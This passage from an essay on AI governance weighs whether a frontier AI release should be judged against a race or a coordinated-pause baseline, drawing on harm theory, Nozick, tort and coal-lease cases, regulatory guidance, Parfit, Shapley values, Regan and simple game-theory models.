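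The careful system in the earlier example lowers the risk of the race from 10 percent to 9.8. Suppose that holding it back would not have changed the competitors' plans. They would have kept racing, and a world where they had all stopped would differ from ours in much more than one missing release. The closest world is then the race baseline, and the release makes people slightly safer. (The account concerns how people actually fare, so an assessor has to adapt it to probabilities. Otherwise even the most reckless release would count as harmless if the catastrophe happened not to occur.)

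Under this account, the baseline is what would really have happened without the release, which isn't always a race. If the other developers would have stopped as soon as this one did, the baseline is a pause, and the careful system adds 4.8 points of risk. If there was a 10 percent chance that they would have stopped, the risk without the release is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5, or 9.5 percent, and the system adds 0.3 points instead of removing 0.2. With these figures, the careful system passes only if the chance is below 4 percent, so a company that relies on the race baseline is making a fairly confident prediction that its rivals would not have stopped.

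The answer also depends on which act the assessor is judging. Suppose all the other developers are ready to sign an agreement to pause that needs everyone's signature, and one company refuses. In the closest world without the refusal, the pause happens. The refusal might add about 5 points of risk, even if the company's later releases add none.

If the company would otherwise have released the reckless system, the closest world without the careful release has an 11 percent risk. The stranger result is that the company then appears to have made everyone 1.2 points safer by not carrying out its own worse plan. The race baseline avoids this because the assessor assumes that the developer holds back, whether or not it would have. In that respect, the race baseline is already more demanding than the counterfactual account.

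### The two assassins

The standard objection to the counterfactual account involves two assassins. One shoots a man dead. The other was hiding nearby and would have killed him a moment later if the first had not. Because the man would have died anyway, the account implies that the first assassin did him almost no harm, which most people find absurd. Philosophers call such a case pre-emption. If both assassins fire at once and either bullet would have been enough to kill him, this is overdetermination, as in the case of the asbestos mines, and the account implies that neither shot harmed him.

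Most people's judgement matches a comparison with a world where neither assassin shoots. That world resembles the pause baseline because both agents behave differently in it. The resemblance is closest when several companies have equally dangerous systems and any one release would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Real races don't fit this case exactly. In the example of three developers who each had an 80 percent chance of success, the third still added 2.88 points, so there is some harm on the counterfactual account.

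The careful system is more like an assassin who shoots to wound, knowing that a replacement would have shot to kill. The victim is much better off than he would have been, but could still reasonably press charges. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) tries to answer five objections, including a similar one that the account makes it hard to see how anyone could harm a person while benefiting them. Another of the five is the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which also applies to long pauses. A ten-year pause would change when many people meet and have children, so different people would be born. Most people born during the race could hardly complain that they would have been better off under a pause, because they would never have existed.

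A defender of the account can accept that the first assassin didn't make the victim worse off and explain the outrage differently. The assassin committed murder, meant to kill and deserves punishment, even if the victim would have been no better off otherwise. An assessor who accepts this reasoning can keep the race baseline for measuring added risk and criticise a reckless developer on other grounds. But a low figure for added risk then isn't evidence that the developer behaved well, just as leaving the victim no worse off doesn't excuse the assassin.

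Philosophers disagree about whether the account can be defended. Bradley, whom Hanna cites for a summary of its virtues, rejects it. Hanna defends it against pre-emption and against a second problem, that it seems to count merely withholding a benefit as harm. In the race, for example, keeping the careful system off the market would leave people exposed to 0.2 points more risk, so a strict application would count the developer's caution as harmful. De Villiers-Botha, in an article also called *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails and that both problems come from the same source in the account itself.

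Another possible reply is that harm is always relative to a contrast. The shot harmed the victim compared with nobody shooting, but not compared with the other assassin shooting. This suits the calculation of added risk, which already needs a stated baseline, but it doesn't settle which contrast should guide a decision. Carlson argues that the counterfactual account is incompatible with the moral and prudential importance of harm, and that treating harm as contrastive doesn't solve the problem. An assessor faces a practical version of that worry, because the company still has to decide whether to go ahead with a release that is harmful on one contrast and beneficial on another.

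Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* offers a way to narrow the choice. Thieme thinks the counterfactual account goes wrong because it evaluates every act by the same criterion. A situation raises particular questions about what is good for someone, and only some alternatives bear directly on them. Applied to AI, this would mean that someone who asks whether one release is bad for them should compare it with no release. Someone who asks whether the race is bad for them should compare it with a pause, even if no single company could have brought the pause about. Some philosophers instead attribute the harm to the two assassins together, which matters for deciding how much one developer is responsible for a joint failure.

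The assassins example shows that an act can be seriously objectionable even when the closest world without it is no better, but it doesn't establish that the right comparison is always with a world where everybody behaves well.

### Baselines set by duty

That further claim needs an argument about duties, and the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion" provides a model. Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. Telling the two apart requires a baseline. Nozick distinguished the statistical baseline, which is the normally expected course of events, from the moral baseline, which is the morally required course of events.

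What normally happens and what ought to happen usually give the same baseline. A robber who demands money at gunpoint threatens something that people neither expect nor deserve. The two baselines differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day promises not to do so the next morning if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since the owner should not be beating the slave or keeping a slave at all. When the baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so the proposal is a threat.

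Like the slave owner's proposal, releasing a careful system during a race may leave people safer than they could otherwise expect, but in more danger than they should have to accept. If developers had a duty to coordinate a pause, the pause is a moral baseline and there is a case for measuring their conduct against it. The analogy fits the industry as a whole better than it fits one company, because the slave owner alone decides whether the beatings continue, whereas a single developer usually can't end the race.

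What the duty requires also matters. A developer might have a duty to stop whatever the others do, to stop only if they stop too, or merely to work for an agreement. If the duty is to stop only if the others do, a developer that carries on when they refuse hasn't broken it. A world where that developer alone does everything it ought to could then look very much like the race, while the pause is the world where all the developers do what they ought to. Nozick's example doesn't separate these worlds because it has only one wrongdoer. A critic could therefore accept that the industry should have paused and still object to judging one developer by the pause baseline.

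Nozick's rule about preferences doesn't resolve this, because the eight billion people exposed to the risk don't all want the same thing. Someone with a fatal illness might prefer the race in the hope of a cure, which is much the same reason Bostrom's models favour short delays. Kiener notes that even in cases with one recipient, Lyons criticised the rule for depending on that person's subjective preference.

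Zimmerman's theory of coercion may be easier to apply, because it uses a statistical baseline and doesn't require a prior judgement about duty. According to Kiener, Zimmerman holds that an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a better situation, for example by offering someone a badly paid job while stopping them from finding work elsewhere. By analogy, a developer that lobbied against a pause or walked out of negotiations can't treat the absence of a pause as something it had no part in. A developer that argued for an agreement and failed to get it has a better claim to the race baseline. The test depends on what the developer did, which outsiders can investigate.

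Moralised accounts can also test a developer's excuse that the race forces it to continue. On the "two-pronged theory" in Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), coercion requires a wrongful proposal and a victim who is morally entitled to give in. In Kiener's examples of the second condition, you may not kill someone to save your flowers from being trampled, but you may be entitled to damage a car to save your arm. Losing market share seems closer to losing the flowers if keeping it means endangering everyone. Competitors who merely build faster also aren't making a proposal, so the developer's excuse fits the theory poorly. Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would be dangerous is different, because it would justify continuing even without any pressure.

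### Is the argument circular?

Opponents of moralised accounts of coercion accuse them of circularity. The same charge applies to the pause baseline if somebody argues as follows:

1. Developers ought to pause, because racing harms people.
2. Racing harms people, because it leaves them worse off than a pause would.
3. A pause is the right comparison, because developers ought to pause.

The third step relies on the duty the first step was supposed to establish. To test a real argument for this mistake, an assessor can delete every claim that racing is harmful and see whether any reason for the duty remains. Several reasons that don't depend on calling the difference harm might remain. Developers could have promised to pause, or a law could require it. Developers might lack the right to impose a serious risk on people who never agreed to it, which is the concern behind Haggstrom's demand for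 majority support. Or they might be able to halve the risk together, from 10 percent to 5, with a sacrifice people would accept.

Once a duty to pause has independent support, we don't need an added-risk calculation to conclude that racing was wrong, so critics can object that the moralised baseline is redundant. But the calculation still shows how much was at stake. Failing to prevent 5 points of risk is worse than failing to prevent 0.05.

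An analyst can also use the pause baseline without claiming that anyone had a duty to pause. "The race is 5 points more dangerous than a pause" can be true even if nobody had that duty, just as a car can be more dangerous than a train that the commuter has no duty to take. The argument becomes circular only when someone treats those 5 points as proof that a developer has wronged people. Whether there is a duty to pause depends partly on the figures. If the pause carried a 12 percent risk, as in one of the earlier examples, nobody would have a duty to prefer it on safety grounds.

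Supporters of the pause baseline also reply that the race baseline isn't morally neutral either. An assessor who uses it treats the other developers' conduct as given, however reckless, and if every company's assessor does this, nobody is held responsible for the recklessness.

Predicting wrongdoing is not the same as approving of it. A surgeon who operates on a stabbing victim rightly compares the operation with leaving the wound untreated, not with a world where the stabbing never happened. The attacker can't use the same comparison to defend the stabbing. A developer is somewhere between the surgeon and the attacker. It didn't create the race alone, but it takes part and may encourage the others, as Mowshowitz objects in Anthropic's case. The race baseline is most convincing when a developer acts like the surgeon, and showing this requires evidence that its participation reduces the danger.

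### Fires and coal

Some fire cases in tort law raise a problem like that of the assassins. Two people carelessly start separate fires, each big enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge and destroy it. Neither person's carelessness makes a difference, because the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway. American courts have generally still held each of them liable. In effect, they look at what would have happened if neither fire had started.

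This supports rejecting "somebody else would have done it" as a complete defence, but it doesn't give an assessor a general rule for calculating added risk. In the fire cases, the house has already burned, and the court can find that each fire was big enough to burn it. Nobody can yet make such a finding about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. And if the careful system lowers the total risk, it is more like a controlled burn than a second fire, because a controlled burn is dangerous in itself but deprives a larger fire of fuel.

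American judges have also examined the claim that competitors would replace any lost supply. The federal Bureau of Land Management approved coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the life of two mines producing about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to about 6 percent of US emissions in 2008. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases would not appreciably change national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

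In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this assumption of perfect substitution arbitrary. The bureau had no data to support it and had itself written that replacement coal would probably cost more. A government forecast that the bureau relied on also contradicted the assumption. In a scenario where coal cost 52 percent more in 2030 than in the main forecast, the country used 16 percent less of it. The judges thought the assumption was irrational as well as unsupported.

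The careful system depends on a similar claim, since it adds 0.4 points and is expected to remove 0.6 by displacing worse systems. If it displaced only half as much danger as its developer expected, it would remove 0.3 points, for a net increase of 0.1, and so fail even against the race baseline. It has to achieve two-thirds of the expected displacement to break even. A developer should therefore have evidence of what its customers would otherwise use and how dangerous those products are.

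The judges wanted the bureau to give a better account of what would happen if this coal stayed in the ground while other companies kept mining, which is a race baseline with proper evidence. They never asked it to imagine that every coal company had stopped, so the ruling doesn't support a pause baseline. They also left the leases in place. The environmental law required the bureau to examine the consequences honestly, but allowed it to choose the more harmful option if it gave rational reasons. In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in such reviews, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, so a court might now decide a similar case differently.

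### What regulators assume

Federal agencies in the United States follow Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, when they compare the costs and benefits of proposed rules. Under the circular, the baseline is normally the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed rule. The 2003 edition is in force. The office replaced it in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, as President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) had directed.

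The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline in much the same way in its guidelines, which cite the now-revoked 2023 circular. The baseline is a forecast of "business as usual", not a description of the present or an ideal. Under the guidelines, analysts should include expected changes in technology, prices and behaviour, and compare the expected future under the rule with the one expected without it. An assessor using this approach to judge a single AI release would forecast what the other developers will do.

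A government considering a compulsory pause would use the same method, with the pause as the policy and the race as the baseline. In the running example, the policy would lower the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, so the shared difference would now count as a benefit of regulation. The government can calculate this benefit without deciding whether developers had a duty to pause. The result is a reason for the government to act, not a measure of one developer's fault.

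The guidelines also contain something close to a moralised baseline. Analysts usually assume that firms fully comply with existing rules, even when some don't. Suppose an existing rule allows factories to emit 60 tons of a pollutant, but they emit 80. A new rule that cuts emissions to 40 tons would remove 20 tons measured from full compliance, or 40 tons measured from current practice.

The main reason for assuming compliance is to avoid double counting. Analysts already credited the first rule with a cut of 40 tons, from 100 to 60. If they credit the second rule with another 40, from 80 to 40, the total is 80 tons, when emissions have fallen by only 60. The EPA lets analysts use actual compliance rates instead where there is good evidence of violations, which is particularly useful when the new rule is meant to fix those violations.

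The convention does show that official analysts sometimes compare a policy with a world they know isn't the real one, and that legal duties can determine what happens in that world. But those duties come from existing rules, and no existing rule requires AI developers to pause. The guidelines also let analysts include a regulation that isn't yet in effect if it is certain to come, but a coordinated pause is far from certain.

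The nearest equivalent for AI would be a race in which every developer obeys the laws that already apply to it, such as California's. If the careful system lowered the risk in the actual race from 10 percent to 9.8, but the risk without it in the law-abiding race were 9 percent, the system would appear to add 0.8 points. All of that increase would come from other developers' violations. An assessor could avoid this by assuming that the others obey the law both with and without the release, but would then need a new estimate of the system's effect, because the system would displace less danger if its competitors were more law-abiding.

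## Deciding how much one developer answers for a joint failure to pause

No single developer can choose a coordinated pause, because it takes all of them. An assessor who thinks the industry should have paused still has to explain how that affects the verdict on one developer. The Spectator (1977) quoted an executive at the arms manufacturer Lockheed, who thought that if the company didn't sell its weapons, "Third World countries will simply shop for them elsewhere". A developer can similarly argue that if it doesn't deploy a frontier model, customers will use a competitor's.

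### "If we don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One reply is that the claim is often false. Glover discusses spirals, according to Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). Staying at home instead of voting for a party that always loses may start a spiral in which the party's support keeps falling, even though the vote itself seems pointless. A release can have a similar effect if it attracts investment to the race or persuades a hesitant rival to hurry.

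A developer may also mistake a small effect for no effect. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that when an act has a small chance of affecting very many people, the large number roughly offsets the small chance. A nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people. If a release raised the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss would be about 800,000 lives.

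Glover also considers fairness, noting that somebody who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, whereas a non-voter doesn't burden anyone. A critic can reply that failing to do your part is unfair even when it burdens nobody. The complaint is weaker when every developer is racing, and strongest against one that races while others hold back, because it profits from their restraint.

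To test the defence at its strongest, suppose there are only three developers and it really is true that one of them stopping makes no difference. With invented figures:

| Developers racing | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One | 10% |
| Two | 10% |
| Three | 10% |

All three developers are racing. If any one of them stopped, the other two would keep racing and the risk would stay at 10 percent, so no single developer's participation adds to the risk. Together, the three add 5 percentage points.

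Ash would pause if the other two developers did. Birch is indifferent to the risk and does whatever pays best, which for now means racing regardless of what the others do. Cedar refuses to pause on any terms. All three can truthfully offer the Lockheed executive's defence, and each adds zero risk measured from the race baseline. If an assessor accepts the defence from all of them, nobody answers for the 5 points. That treats Ash and Cedar alike, although only Ash was ever willing to stop. The same objection applies to a defender who might say that nobody should answer for the 5 points because only a government or the industry as a whole could have changed the outcome.

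### Harm done together

Parfit thinks it is a mistake to look only at the effects of each act by itself. He accepts that when two gunmen fire at once and either bullet would have killed the man, neither gunman harms him. But each still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people. In the same way, Ash, Birch and Cedar could each be acting wrongly even though none of them makes a difference.

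Without some limit, this principle would include bystanders. The man would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the killers. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If each of the three developers would race whatever the others did, the group is all three, because stopping any two leaves the third racing. The bakery that opens during the race is not in the group, because the three developers could have prevented the harm without it.

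Who belongs to the group depends on the developers' actual attitudes. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks someone into drinking poison that will soon cause a painful death. Y knows this, and saves a different person's life in a way that kills the poisoned victim at once and painlessly. Y would not have done this if X hadn't poisoned the victim, so X alone could have prevented the death, and Y is not part of the group that caused it. Ash resembles Y in one respect, since it races only because the others do. If Birch and Cedar had both stopped, Ash would have stopped too, so the smallest group is just Birch and Cedar.

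This seems a reasonable verdict on Ash, but the test fails if all three are like Ash and each would pause if the other two did. Any two could then have got the third to pause by pausing themselves, so there are three equally small groups and no way to choose between them. The same problem arises with the asbestos mines, where any four of the five could have prevented the cancer by protecting the worker, which gives five groups of four. Parfit recognises the difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform to rescue a hundred trapped miners, though the weight of four would have been enough.

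Parfit replies that in such cases we have to look at what each person knew or had reason to believe. Three developers who each had good reason to think the others would never stop are in a different position from three who knew that all of them were willing. Parfit adds that people who did the best they could individually may still have failed to do what they ought. If they could have persuaded their group to achieve something better, they ought to have done so. Ash therefore can't just wait to be asked. A single proposal might be enough among three willing developers, but winning over Birch would probably take money or a change in the law, and nothing would win over Cedar.

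### Parfit's change of mind

Four years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups. Parfit now thought that the two gunmen act wrongly together but that neither acts wrongly individually, judged by the actual effects. What a person ought to do in practice, and whether they deserve blame, depends on what they had reason to believe. Suppose a group of miners is equally likely to be in either of two flooding shafts. Closing the correct floodgate would save ten of them and closing the wrong one would save nobody, while closing a third gate would save nine wherever they are. We ought to close the third gate, even though we know that closing one of the other two would save more.

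A developer can apply this by estimating what its restraint would achieve, given the chance that the others hold back too. None of the three developers can lower the risk by holding back alone, but none raises it by trying. If Ash sees even a slight chance that both of the others will hold back, it should hold back as well, because its restraint could then help lower the risk.

If stopping alone does some harm, the developers are on a lower peak instead. Suppose Ash's products, like the careful system, lower the risk of the race to 9.8 percent. As before, holding back is safer only if the chance that both of the others hold back is above about 4 percent. With Cedar in the race that chance is zero, so Ash has no reason to stop.

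Birch and Cedar seem to be excused by the same arithmetic, since neither could lower the risk by stopping while others raced. Parfit would still ask why they raced, because bad motives can deserve blame even when an act does no extra damage. Blame also isn't a fixed quantity to divide among the participants. Two people who commit a murder together don't each deserve half the blame a lone murderer would, so Birch's racing doesn't reduce Cedar's blame.

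This may seem to leave out the fact that the three of them ought to have stopped. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, tries to preserve that fact by arguing that groups have reasons of their own. Dietz imagines two industrialists who have been asked to release a chemical into the atmosphere. If both do so, they reverse global warming. If neither does, warming kills millions. If only one does, the results are far worse. When both stubbornly refuse, each is doing the best they can given the other's refusal, yet clearly they should both release the chemical. Dietz concludes that the pair has a decisive reason to release it, but that each industrialist has a reason to do their part only if the other will do theirs.

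On this view, the pause is a fair standard for the three developers together, but it gives Ash no reason to stop alone. Dietz also argues that a group's reasons to do good can never change what an individual ought to do, although other kinds of collective reason can. This is plausible in the example because, if Birch and Cedar stopped, Ash could remove 5 points of risk by stopping too, and would need no further reason from the group.

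### Dividing the five points

An assessor may still need a figure for each developer, for instance to divide the cost of a compensation fund. One option is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It is the average amount of risk a developer adds on joining the race, calculated over every possible order in which the developers could join one at a time.

Three developers can join in six orders. Whoever joins first adds 5 points, and the other two add nothing. Each developer comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is:

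**(5 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 5/3, or about 1.67 points**

The three shares add up to the full 5 points, and anyone whose presence never changes the risk, such as the bakery, has a share of zero. The method also works when developers add different amounts of risk. Suppose Cedar is smaller and would raise the risk only from 5 percent to 7 by itself, while Ash or Birch alone would still raise it to 10. Cedar would then add 2 points in the two orders where it comes first and nothing in the other four, so its share would be two-thirds of a point. Ash and Birch would have about 2.17 points each.

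The shares depend on who counts as a separate developer. In the original case, a fourth company just like the others would reduce each share to 1.25 points, although the risk would still be 10 percent. If Cedar split itself into two such companies, its combined share would rise to 2.5 points, and those of Ash and Birch would fall to 1.25. A fund would need a rule about mergers and subsidiaries before it sent bills. Parfit rejects dividing a fixed total when assigning blame, though it makes sense for a bill.

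Using these shares to decide what to do next would be a mistake. Parfit makes this point about equal shares, which the Shapley value gives when the participants are interchangeable. Suppose again that the weight of four people on a platform would save a hundred miners. If there are five volunteers and all of them go to the platform, each has a share of twenty lives. For a volunteer who could instead save ten people elsewhere, going to the platform therefore looks better. But the other four could have saved the miners without the fifth, so those ten people die needlessly. Now suppose there are only four volunteers, and one could save fifty people elsewhere. Each volunteer's share of the hundred is only twenty-five, so leaving looks better, but then fifty people are saved and the hundred miners die.

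A developer could make both mistakes. Suppose Ash can stop, or stay in business and use the revenue to build a defence that lowers the risk by 1 point. If the others will race regardless, Ash should build the defence, since stopping would achieve nothing. If it valued stopping at its share of 1.67 points, it would wrongly stop. Now suppose the others have already stopped, and the defence would remove 2 points. Ash should stop, which removes 5 points, but if it used its share it would build the defence. Its share equals the expected benefit of stopping only if there is a one-in-three chance that neither of the others is racing.

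The shares also don't depend on willingness to pause, so Ash, which would have paused, pays as much as Cedar, which refused. A supporter of the method can accept this, because a company can owe part of the cost of a danger without being at fault, as is often the case with insurance. Anyone who wants to charge Cedar more would have to add a penalty for refusing and justify it separately.

### What people would do and what they could do

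The question of whether Ash should take its rivals' racing as given resembles one that philosophers usually ask about a single person. In their 1986 article *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He could write it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never finish, which would be the worst outcome. Declining would let somebody else do the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version of the case to Holly Goldman, now Holly Smith, in 1978.

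Actualists think the professor should decline, because what matters is what he would do if he accepted. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Both sides agree on all the facts, including that he could write the review but wouldn't.

A company can be in the same position. Suppose releasing its system would raise the risk of a race from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. The company could withhold the system for good and keep the risk at 10 percent. But if it held back now, its managers would lose patience and later release a riskier system, which would raise the risk to 11 percent. An actualist would favour releasing the first system now, and a possibilist would favour withholding both.

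Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape a duty by having a bad character. The Stanford entry gives the example of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. On the actualist view he ought to kill one today, although he could easily kill nobody. Jackson and Pargetter have an answer, which two blog posts quote. In *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate evaluating options from choosing which options to compare. The company ought to release the milder system if we compare only what it could do today, but it ought to withhold both systems if we compare whole courses of action.

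The company can't withhold both systems and also release the milder one, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) argues that it can still meet all its obligations. If it did withhold both, holding back the milder system would no longer lead to the reckless release, so the duty to release it would disappear. Critics may find this of little help in advising a company that is about to give in.

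Possibilism has the opposite weakness, because following its advice can lead to disaster. Woodard, in *What's wrong with possibilism*, gives the example of someone who could board a plane but won't. It is hard to believe that this person should buy a ticket, and harder still to believe that anyone should ignore such predictions when an organisation or many lives are at stake. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, but also a conditional duty to decline if he won't write it.

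Neither actualism nor possibilism supports the pause baseline as it stands. Woodard points out that possibilists consider what the agent could do later but, like actualists, take everyone else's behaviour as it would actually be. The race baseline also takes rivals' behaviour as given, whereas the pause baseline considers what rivals could do.

An assessor needs an additional principle to use that as a verdict on one developer. Woodard finds a parallel in rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. If the best rule for frontier developers is not to race, then Ash, Birch and Cedar are all breaking it, and it doesn't matter that any one of them would have been the only one to stop.

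Following a good rule when others don't can be catastrophic, as it would be for one of Dietz's industrialists. Most versions of rule consequentialism therefore allow exceptions when the stakes are very high. But the stakes are always high when the risk is catastrophe, so AI developers could always claim the exception. To prevent that, a developer that claims it should have to show that stopping alone would make a catastrophe more likely, not merely that it would achieve nothing.

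Woodard prefers a middle position, on which an act's effects and its place in the best pattern of action can both count. Ash might then have some reason to stop because stopping is its part in the best joint plan, but a stronger reason not to stop if stopping alone would do harm. Woodard leaves open whether the pattern can include other people's actions and whether those people must all be willing to co-operate.

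### Doing the best with whoever is willing

Willingness is central to the theory that Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, calls co-operative utilitarianism. Regan explains it with two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

The numbers measure how good the outcome is. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each is doing the best they can given what the other does, so neither has acted wrongly under a theory that judges them one at a time. Yet they could have had 10 instead of 6 if both had pushed. A rule that both should always push would require Whiff to push even when Poof doesn't, which lowers the outcome from 6 to 0.

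Regan's solution is that each person should co-operate with whoever else is co-operating, and do the best possible given how everyone else behaves. Applied to a developer, it has five steps:

1. Be ready to do its part in a joint plan.
2. Find out which other developers are also ready and understand the situation.
3. Predict what the remaining developers will do.
4. Work out the best plan for the willing ones, given that prediction.
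5. Carry out its own part.

Ash is ready to cooperate, looks for partners and finds none, so it should do the best it can alone. Regan compares someone in this position to the only volunteer for a lifeboat that needs a crew of two, who can only offer and wait. An assessor who accepts this view can judge Ash by the race baseline, provided that Ash really did look for partners. If its products lower the risk of the race to 9.8 percent, it does nothing wrong by releasing them.

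Cedar fails at the first step. In Regan's example, Whiff is willing to push but Poof selfishly isn't. Whiff should then make the best of it by not pushing, and Regan holds Poof entirely responsible for the failure to co-operate. Only one party in the example is unwilling, so it doesn't show how to divide responsibility between Cedar and Birch.

Birch also fails, and would still fail if it stopped racing because its products had become unprofitable. In one variation of Regan's example, Poof is selfish but pushes by mistake, and the result is the best possible. Regan denies that this is co-operation, because Poof wasn't trying to achieve a shared aim. Ash should take advantage of such luck, but it can't treat Birch as a partner that will keep to a plan once racing is profitable again.

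Now suppose Birch comes to care about the risk, so it and Ash are both willing to pause while Cedar is still racing. A pause by two developers would leave the risk at 10 percent, so pausing isn't their best plan. Perhaps they could lower it to 8.5 percent by pooling their safety research and pressing for a law that binds Cedar. If they don't, they answer for the 1.5 points of risk they could have removed, because the right comparison for them is the 8.5 percent they could have reached together. The 5 percent risk under a full pause becomes the right comparison only if Cedar is willing as well.

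This lets Regan's theory draw finer distinctions than a choice between two fixed baselines would, but the theory may also be circular. Ash can't know whether Birch is a co-operator without knowing whether Birch regards Ash as one, which depends on what Birch thinks Ash believes, and so on. Regan answers with a decision procedure with a finite number of steps. The parties need the right motives, a correct understanding of the situation and of one another's motives, and no false beliefs at higher levels, but they don't have to settle every level. Each can then rely on the others to carry out the best plan as they see it, without first predicting exactly what they will do.

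In a 1988 draft, Parfit calls the theory extremely complicated and a partial failure, because it doesn't fully explain how people manage to co-operate. He thinks Whiff and Poof only need to predict each other and choose whatever has the best expected result. Since one outcome is clearly the best for both, each can expect the other to aim for it. That works well for two people who trust each other's intentions, but Parfit concedes they would fail if a credible joker told each that the other would choose differently.

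If Ash and Birch, two competing developers, are both willing to pause together but each believes the other would refuse, both will keep racing, and each will be doing the best it can given the other's behaviour. By Regan's standard they have still failed, perhaps innocently, because each has overlooked a willing partner. Ash can therefore rely on the race baseline only if it has good evidence that its rivals would have refused, such as their answers to a specific proposal.

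## Judging how attainable the pause was

Few companies receive a specific proposal to pause, so an assessor usually has to estimate how likely rivals were to agree. The estimate can be rough, because it only has to place the chance of a pause above or below a threshold. That threshold depends on how much the deployment helps during a race and how much safer a pause would be.

### How likely a pause has to be

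In the running example, the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe without the careful system and 9.8 percent with it, and a pause carries 5 percent. Suppose there will be no pause if the developer deploys, and that a pause has probability *q* if the developer holds back. Then:

**risk if the developer holds back = (1 − q) × 10 + q × 5 = 10 − 5q**

This is below 9.8 percent when *q* is more than 0.2 ÷ 5, or 4 percent. Holding back therefore lowers the risk if it raises the chance of a pause from zero to more than 4 percent. More generally:

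**required chance = (risk of the race without the deployment − risk with it) ÷ shared difference**

| Change to the example | Chance of a pause required |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The system lowers the race's risk only to 9.9% | 2% |
| The system lowers the race's risk to 9% | 20% |
| The pause carries a 9% risk instead of 5% | 20% |
| The pause carries a 12% risk | No chance is high enough |

The neutral system doesn't make the race safer, so even a tiny chance of a pause favours holding back. The developer of the reckless system should hold back even if a pause is impossible.

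Pauses that are easy to agree on often achieve less. A six-month slowdown by four American companies would be far easier to arrange than a treaty, but it might lower the risk only to 9 percent. The required chance would then be 20 percent. An assessor who combined the slowdown's likelihood with the treaty's 5 percent risk would be judging a pause that nobody had proposed.

A 4 percent chance of a pause may be harder to reach than it sounds if several companies have to agree. If three rivals each had a 30 percent chance of stopping and decided independently, the chance that all three would stop would be only 2.7 percent. Each would need about a 34 percent chance of stopping for the combined chance to reach 4 percent. In practice they wouldn't decide independently, because each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

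### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell and colleagues (2019), is an early treatment of this problem. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes its description of a collective action problem in which all the developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes that it gains by defecting. That belief may be true whatever the others do, or only because each developer expects the others to race, and game theorists treat these as two different games.

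In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each developer whatever the other does. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each developer considers each outcome, with this developer's score first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other pauses | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This developer pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **This developer races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing if the other pauses, and 1 by racing and 0 by pausing if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Promises to pause don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its own.

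In an assurance game, each developer prefers a joint pause even to racing alone, perhaps because it takes the danger seriously.

| Assurance game | Other pauses | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This developer pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **This developer races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now a developer that is sure the other will pause does best by pausing too. It still races if it expects the other to race, so two developers who both want a pause can keep racing out of mistrust. With these scores, a developer should pause if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to pause. If being left behind scored −3 instead of 0, the developer would need to be more than 80 percent sure the other would pause.

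A penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a developer loses 2 points for racing while the other pauses, its score falls from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get from a joint pause. An assessor who thinks the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma should look for someone able to impose such a penalty. In an assurance game, reliable information about the other developers might be enough to make a pause attainable.

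It is hard to tell from public statements whether a company would honour a joint pause, because a company that hopes to race on after the others stop also has a reason to announce that it will stop if they do. Admitting outside inspectors is better evidence, because a company that planned to cheat would lose much more by it than an honest company would.

### Rivals who would rather race

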